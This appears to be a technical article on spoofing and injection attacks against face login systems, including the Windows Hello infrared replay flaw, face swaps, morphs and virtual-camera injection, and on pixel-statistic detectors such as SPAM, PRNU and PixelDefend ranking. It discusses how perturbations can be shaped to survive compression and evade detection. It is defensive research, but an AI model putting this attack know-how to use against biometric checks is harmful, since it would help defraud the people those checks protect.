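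Hu and colleagues enrolled 22 volunteers of varied origins, aged from their 20s to their 60s, and tested camera modules from HP, Lenovo and Dell. They made 20 attempts per volunteer on each module, and all 1,320 succeeded. A still infrared photograph did not work. They think this is because Windows Hello uses changes between frames, which a check on one image can't measure.

An attacker would rarely have infrared video of the target, so Hu and colleagues also generated it from ordinary color video. They trained a network on a public collection of color and infrared photographs of 725 people, plus nine matched pairs of photographs of each target. They tested the generated video only on the HP module, where it succeeded in 97.73% of attempts. The paper's introduction gives 97.93%, but the reported 10 failures in 440 attempts match the lower figure. All 10 failures involved a white American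 volunteer, and Hu and colleagues suggest the cause was that the faces in the training collection were almost entirely Asian.

With only one matched pair per target, the success rate fell to 61.25%. Since 61.25% of 440 attempts is not a whole number, this test probably had fewer attempts. The method needed at least one infrared photograph of the target, so pictures from social media alone would not have been enough.

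The attack never succeeded when enhanced anti-spoofing was on. This optional setting also used the color camera, and the modified display gave that camera no usable face. The setting made sign-in slower and required good light.

Hu and colleagues reported the flaw to Microsoft and the three manufacturers on September 25, 2024. Microsoft confirmed it in January 2025 and released a patch on April 8, two months earlier than planned. According to Microsoft's release notes (2025), facial recognition now requires the color camera to see a visible face, a deliberate design change. Users may therefore be unable to sign in when the light is low or the lens is covered.

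Microsoft's *Windows Hello Spoofing Vulnerability* (2025), the official record of the flaw, identifies it as CVE-2025-26644 and rates its severity as medium, at 5.1 out of 10. It attributes the flaw to "inadequate detection or handling of adversarial input perturbations," the name of weakness 1039 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalog of types of software flaw. The label is misleading, because a replay adds no adversarial perturbation. The matcher correctly recognizes the enrolled person's face, but the system fails to detect that the face is a recording.

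Despite its title, CWE's *Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations in Automated Recognition Mechanism* also covers inputs that someone has "constructed" to cause a wrong result, which could include a replay. In April 2026 CWE added Windows Hello as the entry's only real-world example, and the description again refers to adversarial perturbations. Anyone who searches these databases for evidence that computed pixel changes have defeated a commercial face login could easily mistake the Windows Hello case for such evidence.

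The same entry recommends checking that inputs are "statistically within the distribution of the training and test data," which is the idea behind a pixel-distribution check. It is unclear whether such a check would have stopped Red Bleed. Hu and colleagues saw noticeable differences between genuine frames and frames recorded from the display, and suggested that a detector might use them, but did not build one. Microsoft's patch relies on a second sensor instead.

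A replay can leave recapture traces, because the face has passed through two cameras and a screen. Fine detail blurs, dark and bright areas may lose contrast, and the screen's grid of pixels can interfere with the sensor's to produce moiré patterns. Early anti-spoofing systems measured these traces with texture statistics such as the local binary pattern, which records whether each pixel's neighbors are brighter or darker than the pixel itself.

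The strength of the noise is less informative. Suppose the original recording has noise with a standard deviation of 3 levels, which the screen and second lens blur down to 1. The second camera adds its own noise of 3 levels. The total is √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2 levels, almost the same as the 3 levels in a genuine capture.

The evidence on recapture traces is mixed. Cao and colleagues' anti-spoofing model rejected 93% of prints in ordinary light, but the detectors in the Ghost Attack study accepted nearly all photographs shown on a laptop screen. Detection evidently depends on the screen or paper, the camera, and the detector's training examples.

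### Face swaps and morphs

An attacker can prepare a false face by face swapping or morphing, then show it to a camera or inject it. A face swap replaces the face in a video with someone else's while keeping the original head movements and expressions. Typically, one part of a neural network encodes the pose and expression in each frame, and another part draws the target's face to match. Software then blends the new face into the frame. If this runs fast enough for live video, an attacker can turn their head or blink when prompted, and the swapped face does the same. Red Bleed also used a face swap to place the generated infrared faces into the original videos.

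In a face-swapped frame, a network generated the face, but the hair, neck and background still contain the camera's noise. A check on the full frame can look for a mismatch between the face and its surroundings. An aligned crop contains mostly generated pixels, so a check on it has little genuine background to compare them with. Video compression makes both checks harder by removing fine noise from the whole frame.

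A morph is one image blended from two people, with the aim that both of them match it. The main risk is at enrollment. If a service accepts a morph as one person's enrolled photograph, the other person can later use the account with their own unaltered face. The simplest method lines up the eyes, nose and mouth in photographs *a* and *b*, then averages the pixel values:

m = α · a + (1 − α) · b

With α = 0.5, both people contribute equally. The attack succeeds only if the morph matches both people, which is difficult with a simple morph. Fitzsimmons and Czajka made 100 morphs with an open-source program to compare with their own Ghost Attack. At a false match rate of 5%, the share that matched both people was 29.5% for VGG-Face, about 5% for ArcFace and buffalo_l, and zero for the other two matchers. For the Ghost Attack, this share never exceeded 0.4%, so it is not a morph in the usual sense,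 even though it also blends two faces.

Averaging two photographs to make a digital morph reduces their noise. If each has independent noise with a standard deviation of 3 levels, the average has a standard deviation of √((0.5 × 3)² + (0.5 × 3)²), or about 2.1 levels. Aligning the facial features smooths the image further, so a digital morph can have unusually little noise. The Ghost Attack doesn't reduce the camera's noise this way, because it blends light before the camera adds any. Low noise is only a weak sign of a morph, however, since many phones remove noise automatically. Printing and scanning a morph also adds noise from the scanner.

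### Replacing the camera's feed

Injection attacks commonly use a virtual camera, which is software that an application treats as a real camera but which supplies a prepared video. CyberSec24's *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver's Licenses Are Targeted* (2026) also describes software that imitates the device submitting the video, and criminals who replay genuine photographs or videos stolen from the victim.

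Such tools are in circulation. *Researchers uncover Android toolkit built to fool live identity checks* (Okunytė, 2026) reported in August that researchers at Cybernews, a security news site, had found a toolkit that makes false photographs and videos appear as a live camera feed. Attacks on Android apps seem to succeed widely. *Biometric authentication and how to bypass it* (Laskov, 2026) summarized an eight-month study in which Dan Borgogno and Javier Bernardo looked for ways to pass biometric checks with deepfakes and synthetic identities. They tested eight banking and financial apps and five software kits that developers use to add such checks, and found at least one way to bypass each.

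It is harder to say how common these attacks are. CyberSec24 cites Entrust, which sells identity checks, as reporting a 165% rise in deepfake detections over the previous year. The number of detections also depends on how many checks the company runs and how good its detectors are, so attacks may have grown by more or less. The word "deepfake" adds to the confusion because it describes a video's content, not how the video reached the system. *Beyond 'deepfake'* (Singal, 2026) reports that the identity verification company Persona and researchers at the University at Buffalo published a common vocabulary for selfie fraud in September.

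Injection matters particularly for a pixel check because no camera changes the image after the attacker has prepared it. A computed perturbation of 1 or 2 levels, which would be lost if a camera captured the image, can reach the matcher intact unless the application resizes or compresses the frame first. The attacker also controls every statistic of the file. For example, a generated face starts with no sensor noise, but the attacker can add random noise with a standard deviation of 3 levels to make the noise strength look normal. Copying the finer structure of real noise takes more work, because real noise varies with brightness and is usually similar in neighboring pixels.

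A stolen recording of the enrolled person is the hardest case to detect. It is a genuine capture with the statistics of the camera that made it, so a check whose reference images come from many kinds of phone is unlikely to reject it. The check is more likely to catch it if every legitimate image comes from one known camera model, as at an office door, because a recording from a different camera may have unusual noise, color or compression.

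## Choosing which pixel statistics to measure

A useful statistic changes more when an attacker alters an image than from one genuine capture to the next. The candidates differ mainly in how much they depend on where pixels lie. A brightness histogram ignores position, differences between neighboring pixels depend only on which pixels are adjacent, and a test of the camera's noise pattern depends on every pixel's exact position on the sensor.

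Suppose the brightness of a face crop has a standard deviation of 50 levels, because the crop contains dark hair, bright skin and shadows. The difference between neighboring skin pixels has a standard deviation of only 2 levels. An attacker then changes every pixel by +8 or −8, choosing each sign independently.

### Brightness and color histograms

A histogram records the share of pixels at each value *v*:

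h(v) = (number of pixels with value v) / N

A color image has one histogram for each of red, green and blue. A few numbers called moments summarize each one:

mean μ = Σ v · h(v)

variance σ² = Σ (v − μ)² · h(v)

skewness = Σ ((v − μ)/σ)³ · h(v)

The mean responds to exposure and the variance to contrast. Skewness shows whether the extreme values lie mostly on the dark or the bright side.

In the example, the attack adds 8² to the variance, so the standard deviation rises from 50 to √(50² + 8²), or 50.6. The user could cause a larger change by turning their head. Shuffling all the pixels would leave the histogram unchanged, so a histogram can't show whether the skin has become rougher.

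Histograms are more useful against attacks that change color, such as the colored light of AdvColor. They can also help detect generated faces. *Detecting GAN-generated Imagery using Color Cues* (2018) measured the share of pixels at or above 240, 245, 250 and 255, and at or below 0, 5, 10 and 15. The idea was that early image generators normalized their values in a way that suppressed very bright and very dark pixels. A genuine face in soft, even light may also have few of either, so their absence is only weak evidence that a single image was generated.

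Newer generators still leave color traces. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *CoDA*, compared 100,000 photographs with more than 60,000 images from each of several generators. They used two summaries of the histogram:

entropy = −Σ h(v) · log₂ h(v)

roughness = √( Σ (h(v+1) − h(v))² )

Entropy is high when pixels are spread over many values, and roughness is high when the histogram has sharp peaks. Generated images typically had lower entropy and rougher histograms than real ones. The color histograms still differed when Jia and colleagues generated a matching image from each real one, so the choice of subject doesn't explain the differences. The researchers suggest that a camera's color processing produces smoother distributions, while generators have no such physical constraint.

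*Chroma Clues* (Uhlenbrock, Cozzolino and Riess, 2026) offers a more specific explanation. Many generators are trained to minimize LPIPS, a measure of visual difference. When Uhlenbrock and colleagues added noise to photographs, LPIPS was much more sensitive to errors in brightness than in color, so training does less to correct a generator's color statistics. A simple classifier using their color features averaged 93.27% accuracy in generalization tests.

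Neither result applies directly to a login. The photographs in Jia and colleagues' comparison came from general collections, whereas a close crop of a face is mostly skin and naturally has few hues, so low entropy may be normal there. An attacker may also be able to correct the colors. *Exposing GAN-synthesized Faces Using Landmark Locations* (2019) warned that simple post-processing could remove the color differences of early generated faces, although Uhlenbrock and colleagues report strong robustness to six kinds of post-processing.

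### Distances between histograms

Moments discard most of a histogram's shape. A check can instead compare the whole histogram *h* with a reference histogram *r*, for example, the average over genuine captures. Two common distances are:

chi-square: χ² = Σ (h(v) − r(v))² / (h(v) + r(v))

Kolmogorov-Smirnov: D = max |H(v) − R(v)|

H(v) and R(v) are each the share of pixels with value *v* or less. Chi-square ranges from 0 to 2 and compares each value separately. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance ranges from 0 to 1 and responds to broad shifts.

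The table gives approximate distances for a smooth, bell-shaped histogram with a standard deviation of 50. The first row is for an image with every second brightness level empty, which can happen when software stretches the contrast.

| Change to the image | Chi-square | KS |
|---|---|---|
| Every second brightness level empty | 0.67 | 0.008 |
| Every pixel 5 levels brighter | 0.005 | 0.04 |
| +8 or −8 at random | 0.0002 | 0.003 |

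Chi-square is good at finding the gaps that editing leaves, and KS is better at finding a change of lighting. Neither is useful against the attack in the example, because the attack's effect on each distance is smaller than that of random sampling alone. For a crop of 112 by 112 pixels, which has 12,544 brightness values, random sampling would produce a chi-square distance of about 0.01 and a KS distance of about 0.008.

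The KS distance also has a standard significance test, but it is easy to misuse here. *Effective and Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples via Benford-Fourier Coefficients* (2020) explains that the one-sample version compares data with a fixed distribution, while the two-sample version compares two sets of data. Both assume independent observations. With 12,544 independent pixels, any distance above about 0.012 would be significant at the 5% level in the one-sample test, so a genuine user whose face was 5 levels brighter than the reference would be rejected. It is better to treat the distance as a score and compare it with the scores of other genuine captures.

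### Differences between neighboring pixels

The simplest local statistic is the difference between a pixel and the one to its right:

d(i, j) = x(i, j) − x(i, j+1)

The attack in the example changes both pixels, so it adds 8² to the variance twice. The standard deviation of the differences on the skin rises from 2 to √(2² + 8² + 8²), or 11.5. The next table gives the results for smaller changes.

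| Change to each pixel | Standard deviation of brightness | Standard deviation of neighbor differences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 2.0 |
| +1 or −1 | 50.01 | 2.4 |
| +2 or −2 | 50.04 | 3.5 |
| +4 or −4 | 50.2 | 6.0 |
| +8 or −8 | 50.6 | 11.5 |

A change of 8 levels makes the differences almost six times as large but barely affects the histogram. A change of 1 level raises them by only about a fifth, and a slightly noisier camera could do the same.

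The example favors the defender because the signs are independent. If neighboring pixels tend to change in the same direction, part of the change cancels in the difference. If neighboring changes have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the difference is √(2² + 2 · 8² · (1 − ρ)). For ρ = 0.75, this is 6.0, the same as for an independent change of half the size.

Brightness also varies smoothly across a cheek, which adds to the differences even in an unattacked image. A better method is to predict each pixel from all eight neighbors and measure the error. Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, borrowed such a predictor from steganalysis, the detection of messages hidden in images. The predictor takes half the sum of the four side neighbors and subtracts a quarter of the sum of the four corner neighbors. If the side neighbors are 118, 122, 119 and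 121 and the corner neighbors are 117, 121, 119 and 123, the prediction is 240 − 120 = 120. If the pixel's actual value is 128, the error is 8.

Schöttle and colleagues averaged these errors over the image, giving less weight to areas that are hard to predict. Positive and negative errors can cancel in such an average, so a check on photographs should average their squares or absolute values instead. They tested the method on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, with a threshold that rejected no genuine images. It detected no attacks with a budget of about 13 levels, 53% at about 26 levels and 98% at about 38. Attacks on faces typically have a budget of only 8 levels. When the network had been trained to resist attacks, the method detected only 5% of them, even at about 77 levels. Schöttle and colleagues observed that those attacks changed pixels more uniformly, which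 makes the errors cancel in the average.

A single average discards the pattern of the differences. In the example, the attack changes each difference by −16, 0 or +16, so the differences fall into three separate groups, which natural skin would not produce. Steganalysis uses counts that preserve such patterns. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View*, tested two sets of these features:

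- **SPAM** records how likely each difference is, given the two before it in the same direction. It uses only differences from −3 to 3, which gives 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 combinations. Averaging the horizontal and vertical directions, and separately the diagonal ones, produces 686 features.
- **SRM** (Spatial Rich Model) predicts each pixel in 45 ways, rounds the prediction errors to a few levels, and counts how often each combination of four neighboring errors occurs. It has 34,671 features.

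Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on each set. They used 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of images of objects, and an attacked copy of each photograph. The accuracy figures below are averages over genuine and attacked images. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner are attacks that look for the smallest change that works, instead of using a fixed limit on the size of the change.

| Attack | SPAM | SRM |
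|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM), budget 2 | 94.6% | 97.7% |
| One step (FGSM), budget 8 | 97.1% | 99.0% |
| Many steps, budget 2 | 94.1% | 96.8% |
| DeepFool | 85.2% | 94.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 68.7% | 89.5% |

These results at a budget of 2 are much better than the worked example suggests, because the classifiers used hundreds or thousands of features and were trained on the same attack. They still raised many false alarms, with the SPAM classifier wrongly flagging about 5% of genuine images when tested against the one-step attack.

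In a stricter test, Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020, *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*) trained detectors only on FGSM images and tested them on four attacks, with the false alarm rate fixed at 5%. Detectors using SRM features computed from brightness detected 65% to 80% of attacks, and those that also used color detected 81% to 92%. Color helps because the three channels of a natural photograph are closely related, and a perturbation can disturb that relationship even when each channel looks normal. Bonnet and colleagues also found that an attacker can choose changes that make the color features nearly useless.

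Liu and colleagues warn that their features work poorly on very small images, and a 112 by 112 face crop has fewer pixels than SRM has features. According to Kilany and Mahfouz, detectors designed for object recognition also often fail on face verification. SPAM is probably more practical for a first version, and measuring it on the full-resolution face provides more pixels to count.

### Principal components

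Neighbor differences rely on the assumption that nearby pixels should be similar. Principal component analysis (PCA) instead uses genuine images to determine which patterns are common. It finds a set of perpendicular directions in pixel space, ordered by how much genuine images vary along them. The first might correspond to overall brightness, and the last to fine patterns that rarely occur in photographs.

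In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, used the last components to detect attacks. They first subtracted the average image, then computed

z = Σ^(−1/2) Uᵀ x

The columns of *U* are the principal components, and Σ holds the variance of genuine images along each one. Whitening scales every entry of *z* to a variance of 1 across genuine images. The statistic was the variance of the last entries of *z* for a single image.

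The last entries are useful because a change to the pixels increases their variance by the largest proportion. An independent change of +8 or −8 to each pixel adds a variance of 64 along every component. If genuine images have a variance of 10,000 along an early component, the total rises to 10,064, an increase of 0.64%. Along a late component with a variance of 1, it rises to 65. *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection* (2022) derives the same relationship and reports that attacked and clean images overlapped on the major components but separated clearly on the least significant ones.

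Hendrycks and Gimpel reported an AUC of 1.00 for one-step attacks on three sets of small images, and 0.92 to 1.00 for multi-step attacks. However, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) found that their method was effective only on MNIST.

PCA on faces is also limited by the number of reference images. An aligned color crop of 112 by 112 pixels has 37,632 values, but a reference set of 5,000 images can have nonzero variance along at most 4,999 components. The remaining directions have a measured variance of zero, even though new genuine images will vary along them, so the statistic would be unreliable in the directions where it is supposed to work best. Small patches avoid this problem because an 8 by 8 patch has only 64 brightness values.

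### Frequencies and first digits

The principal components of small photographic patches closely resemble waves of different frequencies, so a check can use fixed waves instead of learning the components. The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses, does this for each block of 8 by 8 pixels:

F(u, v) = ¼ c(u) c(v) Σₓ Σᵧ p(x, y) cos((2x+1)uπ/16) cos((2y+1)vπ/16)

Here p(x, y) is a pixel value, *u* and *v* run from 0 to 7, c(0) = 1/√2, and all other values of *c* are 1. F(0, 0) measures the block's average brightness, and high values of *u* and *v* correspond to fine detail.

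If the noise on the skin is independent between pixels, a difference with a standard deviation of 2 implies a noise variance of 2, which is also the average square of a high-frequency coefficient where the skin has no fine texture. The attack in the example adds 64, raising that average to 66. A low-frequency coefficient may already have an average square in the thousands because of shading, so adding 64 changes it little. The energy in the higher frequencies, or its share of the total, is therefore the useful statistic.

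*SpectralDefense* (Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues, 2021) applied the related Fourier transform to images of 32 by 32 pixels and, for each attack, trained a simple classifier on the magnitudes of the coefficients. With a budget of about 8 levels, the AUC was 0.997 for FGSM and 0.979 for PGD, but only 0.609 for DeepFool and 0.561 for Carlini-Wagner. The last two attacks keep their changes as small as possible, which leaves little energy to measure. The phases of the coefficients, which describe where each wave's peaks lie, did not help detect any attack.

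False faces can also be detected from the frequencies in an image, which include traces left by photographing a print or screen. A low-resolution generated face enlarged to fit a frame should have little high-frequency energy. *FA³-CLIP* (2025) found clear differences between the average frequency histograms of live faces, physical attacks and digital attacks, using 1,000 images of each. Averages can differ clearly even if many individual images overlap, so this doesn't establish how well a frequency test would work on one login.

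For a face swap, it makes more sense to compare regions within the frame. *Evidence Packing for Cross-Domain Image Deepfake Detection with LVLMs* (2026) describes one way to do this. It divides the image into patches and calculates the share of DCT energy in each frequency band:

qₖ = eₖ / Σ eⱼ

Here eₖ is the energy in band *k*. The method then measures how far each patch's shares are from the image average. Hair and skin naturally have different frequencies, so a face check should compare each region with the same region in genuine captures.

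Another option is to look at first digits. Benford's law describes how often each digit from 1 to 9 comes first in many kinds of numerical data:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, the first digit of a number should be 1 about 30% of the time and 9 less than 5%. Raw pixel values rarely follow this law because they only run from 0 to 255, but some transformed values do. In *Benford's law*, Zago, Baldissera and colleagues (2021) measured how sharply brightness changes at each pixel, counted the first digits of the results, and computed their KS distance from Benford's law. The best threshold separated 94.7% of images for a PGD attack that limited the change to each pixel, and 81.8% for one that limited the overall size of the perturbation. They chose the thresholds that gave the highest separation, so performance on new images could be lower.

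Benford's law works best on values that span a wide range of sizes, and the values in a tight face crop may not. With independent, bell-shaped noise of the strength in the example, sharpness values on smooth skin are mostly between 2 and 10. Only about 18% of them would start with the digit 1, even without an attack. A face check should therefore compare digit frequencies with those of genuine face captures rather than with Benford's formula.

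First digits may be more useful for detecting earlier compression. *On the use of Benford's law to detect GAN-generated images* (2020) notes that DCT coefficients of natural images generally follow the law, and that forensic analysts use departures from it to tell whether an image was JPEG-compressed once or twice. If an application normally receives uncompressed frames from the camera, signs of earlier compression suggest that a frame came from a file.

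### The camera's noise pattern

All of these statistics describe what genuine images look like in general, whereas photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU) can link an image to a particular camera. Small manufacturing differences make some elements of a sensor respond slightly more to light than others, which leaves a faint pattern in the same place in every picture the camera takes.

To measure it, software removes the noise from an image *I* with a denoising filter *D* and keeps the part that the filter removed:

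W = I − D(I)

Averaging these residuals over many images from one camera gives a reference pattern *K*. The software then computes the correlation between *K* and the residual of a new image:

ρ = Σ (W − W̄)(K − K̄) / √( Σ (W − W̄)² · Σ (K − K̄)² )

The sums run over all pixels, and the bars denote averages. *Image Generation Models* (2026) explains that a low correlation can be evidence of manipulation if someone claims the image came from that camera. *Media Forensics and DeepFakes* (2020) warns that the pattern is weak and that leftover image content can easily obscure it, so a low correlation in one frame isn't conclusive.

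PRNU is the best candidate among these statistics for catching a stolen recording from a different camera. It requires reference frames from each legitimate camera, which are easy to collect for a single office door but hard to collect for a bank whose customers use millions of phones. PRNU can also expose a face swap if the camera's pattern is present in the background but missing from the face. *Fusion-based Few-Shot Morphing Attack Detection and Fingerprinting* (2022) uses PRNU to look for morphs, because aligning and blending two photographs disturbs both cameras' patterns.

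Small perturbations may leave an image's correlation with its camera's stable pattern high enough to pass. Suppose the residual has a standard deviation of 3 levels, of which the stable pattern contributes 0.3. The correlation with the right camera is then 0.3/3, or 0.10. Adding 8 or −8 to every pixel lowers it to 0.3/√(3² + 8²), or 0.035. Over 12,544 pixels, correlations with an unrelated pattern would have a standard deviation of about 0.009. The altered image's correlation is about four times that, so the image would still appear to come from the right camera. A presentation attack on that camera also passes, because the camera does take the image.

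### What resizing, alignment and compression do to the traces

Every step between the camera and the matcher alters these statistics, including saving the image. An attack may calculate a change of 0.3 levels to a pixel, which disappears when software rounds the value to a whole number to save it. Bonnet and colleagues note that rounding can partly destroy weak perturbations and undo the attack altogether.

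Nguyen, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Correcting Adversarial Images Using Image Processing Operations*, measured how fragile perturbations are. They started with 531 images that a network misclassified after a many-step attack, and 1,000 normal images that it classified correctly.

| Operation | Attacked images still misclassified (of 531) | Normal images misclassified (of 1,000) |
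|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 100 | 529 | 6 |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 52 | 29 |
| Resizing to 95% | 55 | 34 |
| Rotation by 2 degrees | 72 | 54 |

Mild processing stopped about nine in ten of these attacks. An attack that works on the matcher must have survived the system's own processing, because the attacker either prepared for it or made a large enough change to the image.

Resizing and alignment blend neighboring pixels. Averaging each 4 by 4 block into one pixel cuts independent noise to a quarter of its strength, so differences of 2 levels between neighboring skin pixels become 0.5. An independent perturbation shrinks by the same factor, but real skin texture shrinks less and makes up more of what remains. The amount of blending also depends on how close the user stands. A nearby face might shrink by a factor of four while a distant one keeps its size, so differences in genuine crops could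 range from 0.5 to 2. With that much variation, a rise from 2 to 2.4 is impossible to recognize.

Rotation also creates bands of stronger and weaker noise in the aligned crop. When a new pixel falls exactly on an old one, it keeps the old pixel's noise, but when it falls midway between four old pixels, a common method averages them, which halves the noise. Rotation moves the PRNU pattern out of alignment with the reference as well, unless the software rotates the reference in the same way.

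JPEG compression mostly removes fine detail. It divides each DCT coefficient by a step size, rounds the result to a whole number, and multiplies by the step size. In a widely used table for quality 50, the step for the highest frequency is 99, so a coefficient smaller than 49.5 becomes zero. The attack in the example gives these coefficients a standard deviation of about 8, so almost none would survive. The steps for some low frequencies are only 10 or 11, so more of the attack's change survives there.

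*MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) measured this loss for perturbations meant to protect photographs from misuse by deepfake software. At quality 50, the highest-frequency coefficients kept only 15% to 20% of their magnitude, while low-frequency ones kept 80% to 90%. The method therefore learned to place its changes at low and middle frequencies. An attacker on a face login could do the same, which would also make the change harder to detect. If all the pixels in each 8-by-8 block change by the same +8 or −8, only one in eight horizontal neighbor pairs crosses a boundary between blocks, so the standard deviation of the differences rises to √(2² + 128/8), or 4.5, instead of 11.5.

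For these reasons, software should measure most pixel statistics on the original frame, before resizing, alignment or compression. The face detector can supply a box, and the software can measure the pixels inside it at their original resolution. If the application receives only compressed video, the reference captures need the same compression settings. If an attacker can alter the crop after alignment, as in Mahmoudifar's tests, the software should take a second measurement at that point.

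Measuring statistics before resizing also helps against image-scaling attacks, in which a large image turns into a different one when software shrinks it. Some resizing methods read only a few of the original pixels. If software shrinks an image from 1,120 by 1,120 to 112 by 112 by keeping one pixel from each 10-by-10 block, an attacker can control the entire result by changing 1% of the pixels. The small image may then have ordinary statistics, but *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) found that the large one contains a regular pattern that is obvious in its frequency spectrum. It also found that averaging over more pixels when resizing forces the attacker to change much more of the image.

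*Decamouflage* (2020) found that a color histogram is a poor test for this attack. A better test is to shrink the image, enlarge it again, and calculate the mean squared difference from the original, pixel by pixel. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that this comparison is also harder for an informed attacker to evade than a histogram, which summarizes all the pixels together.

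### Matching statistics to attacks

No single statistic covers every kind of attack. A reasonable starting set for a known camera is average color, differences between neighboring skin pixels, high-frequency energy by region, and PRNU if reference frames are available. Many entries in the table below are inferences from how each attack forms its pixels, because few of these statistics have published results on face logins.

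| Attack | Statistics most likely to help | Statistics likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Computed change of about 8 levels | Neighbor differences, SPAM or SRM, high-frequency energy | Brightness histogram, PRNU |
| Computed change of 1 or 2 levels | SPAM or SRM on uncompressed frames | Histograms, simple noise strength, PRNU |
| Printed glasses or other worn pattern | Color and frequency by region | Noise strength, PRNU |
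| Colored light on a print | Average color and channel ratios | Noise strength, PRNU |
| Print or screen replay | High-frequency energy, regular peaks in frequency | Noise strength, PRNU |
| Reflected face | Contrast and frequency by region, both weak | Noise strength, PRNU |
| Injected generated face | Color statistics, high-frequency energy, PRNU for a known camera | Average brightness |
| Injected face swap | Frequency and PRNU, compared between face and background | Averages over the whole frame |
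| Digital morph | Noise strength, PRNU | Color histogram |
| Image-scaling attack | Shrink-and-enlarge comparison, frequency at full size | Color histogram, anything measured after resizing |
| Injected stolen recording | PRNU for a known camera, signs of earlier compression | Most general image statistics |

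## Comparing one image, or a batch, with a reference set

A login system has to accept or refuse one image, usually within a few seconds. Many statistical tests instead work on a set of images, because a set can reveal a change that is too small to detect in any single image.

Suppose the standard deviation of neighbor differences averages 2.0 levels across genuine captures and typically varies by 0.4 levels from one capture to the next. An attack that raises it to 2.4 leaves each image well within the normal range. But the average over 50 genuine images varies by only 0.4/√50, or about 0.06 levels. If all 50 images are attacks, the average shifts by 0.4 levels, about seven times its chance variation.

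A face authentication system can't collect 50 images before deciding on a login, and most batches of real logins contain few attacks or none. Refusing a login therefore requires a test that works on one image.

### The rank of one image

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, built a detector of this kind. It uses PixelCNN, a neural network that goes through an image row by row and predicts each pixel value from the ones before it. Multiplying the probabilities it gave to the actual values produces the likelihood of the whole image:

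p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Here p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) is the probability of the third value given the first two. On smooth skin, after values of 120, 121 and 120, the network might give 121 a probability of 0.15 and 129 a probability of 0.001. An attack that raises that pixel from 121 to 129 makes the image much less likely.

Even slight drops in the probability of each pixel value add up over a whole image. If a perturbation lowers the typical probability of the 37,632 values in a 112 by 112 color crop from 1/16 to 1/17, the likelihood of the image falls by a factor of about 10⁹⁹¹. PixelCNN can therefore respond to changes that people can't see, without any information about the attack or the matcher.

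A low likelihood isn't enough to refuse an image, because genuine images also differ enormously. A beard or a patterned scarf is much harder to predict than a smooth cheek. Song and colleagues therefore ranked each new image among N reference images and calculated a p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this unusual if the image were genuine:

p = (T + 1) / (N + 1)

T is the number of reference images that are no more likely than the new one. For example, if T is 12 and there are 9,999 reference images, p is 13/10,000, or 0.0013.

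The formula works because a genuine new image is interchangeable with the reference images. It is equally likely to take any of the 10,000 places in the combined ranking, and only 13 of those places are this low. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(N + 1), so with 99 reference images, even the strangest input gets a p-value of 0.01.

Two common shortcuts can prevent a new image from being interchangeable with the references. One is to collect many reference images from a few people. Ten thousand captures of 50 employees show how 50 faces vary, so a new employee may rank low just because they are new. The other is to use the same images for training the network and for ranking. A network often gives higher likelihoods to its training images, which would push genuine new images down the ranking. Song and colleagues did reuse their training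 images as the reference set, but they found that the p-values of new, unaltered images were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. A face check with fewer images is more at risk, so it should use separate images for the ranking.

### What PixelDefend detected

Song and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, at 32 by 32 pixels. They attacked an ordinary image classifier with changes of up to 8 levels and compared the p-values of the attacked and unaltered images. The attacked images had systematically lower likelihoods. The detector worked especially well against FGSM and a many-step attack similar to PGD. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner make smaller changes, but their p-values still differed noticeably from those of unaltered images.

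The detector responded just as readily to random noise of up to 8 levels. This noise lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 92% to 87%, whereas the many-step attack lowered it to zero. A low p-value is therefore evidence that an image is unusual, but not that anyone has attacked it. At a login, a noisy photo taken in a dark room could get the same p-value as an attack.

Song and colleagues found that PixelCNN is also much better at detecting changes that lower an image's likelihood than changes that raise it. This is a weakness for face authentication, because some false faces are probably too smooth. A digital morph or an enlarged low-resolution face has pixels that are easy to predict from their neighbors, so its likelihood may be unusually high.

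A simple remedy is to check both ends of the ranking. Suppose a smooth generated face is more likely than 9,990 of the 9,999 reference images. The original formula gives a p-value of 0.9991, which looks normal. Counting from the other end, only 9 reference images are at least as likely, which gives 10/10,000, or 0.001. Doubling the smaller of the two values corrects for checking both ends and gives a final p-value of 0.002. The doubling makes the test slightly less sensitive to images with low likelihoods.

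An adversarial image's likelihood can also be restored. PixelDefend was mainly meant to clean images by changing each pixel value, by at most 16 levels, to the one most probable under PixelCNN. After cleaning, the p-values of DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images were barely distinguishable from those of normal images. Cleaning also undid most of these attacks, so restoring the likelihood doesn't by itself help an attacker get past the defence, but later attackers did defeat PixelDefend by designing their images to counter it.

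### Using the rank with pixel statistics

The rank formula works with any single number computed from an image, so a login check doesn't need PixelCNN. For neighbor differences, where high values are suspicious, T becomes the number of reference images whose value is at least as high as the new image's. If T is 4 and there are 999 reference images, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005.

A check with several statistics can combine them into one number before ranking. It first converts each statistic to a z-score, the distance from the reference average in standard deviations. Adding up the squared z-scores would ignore the fact that some statistics normally rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account. For two statistics with correlation ρ, it is

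D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

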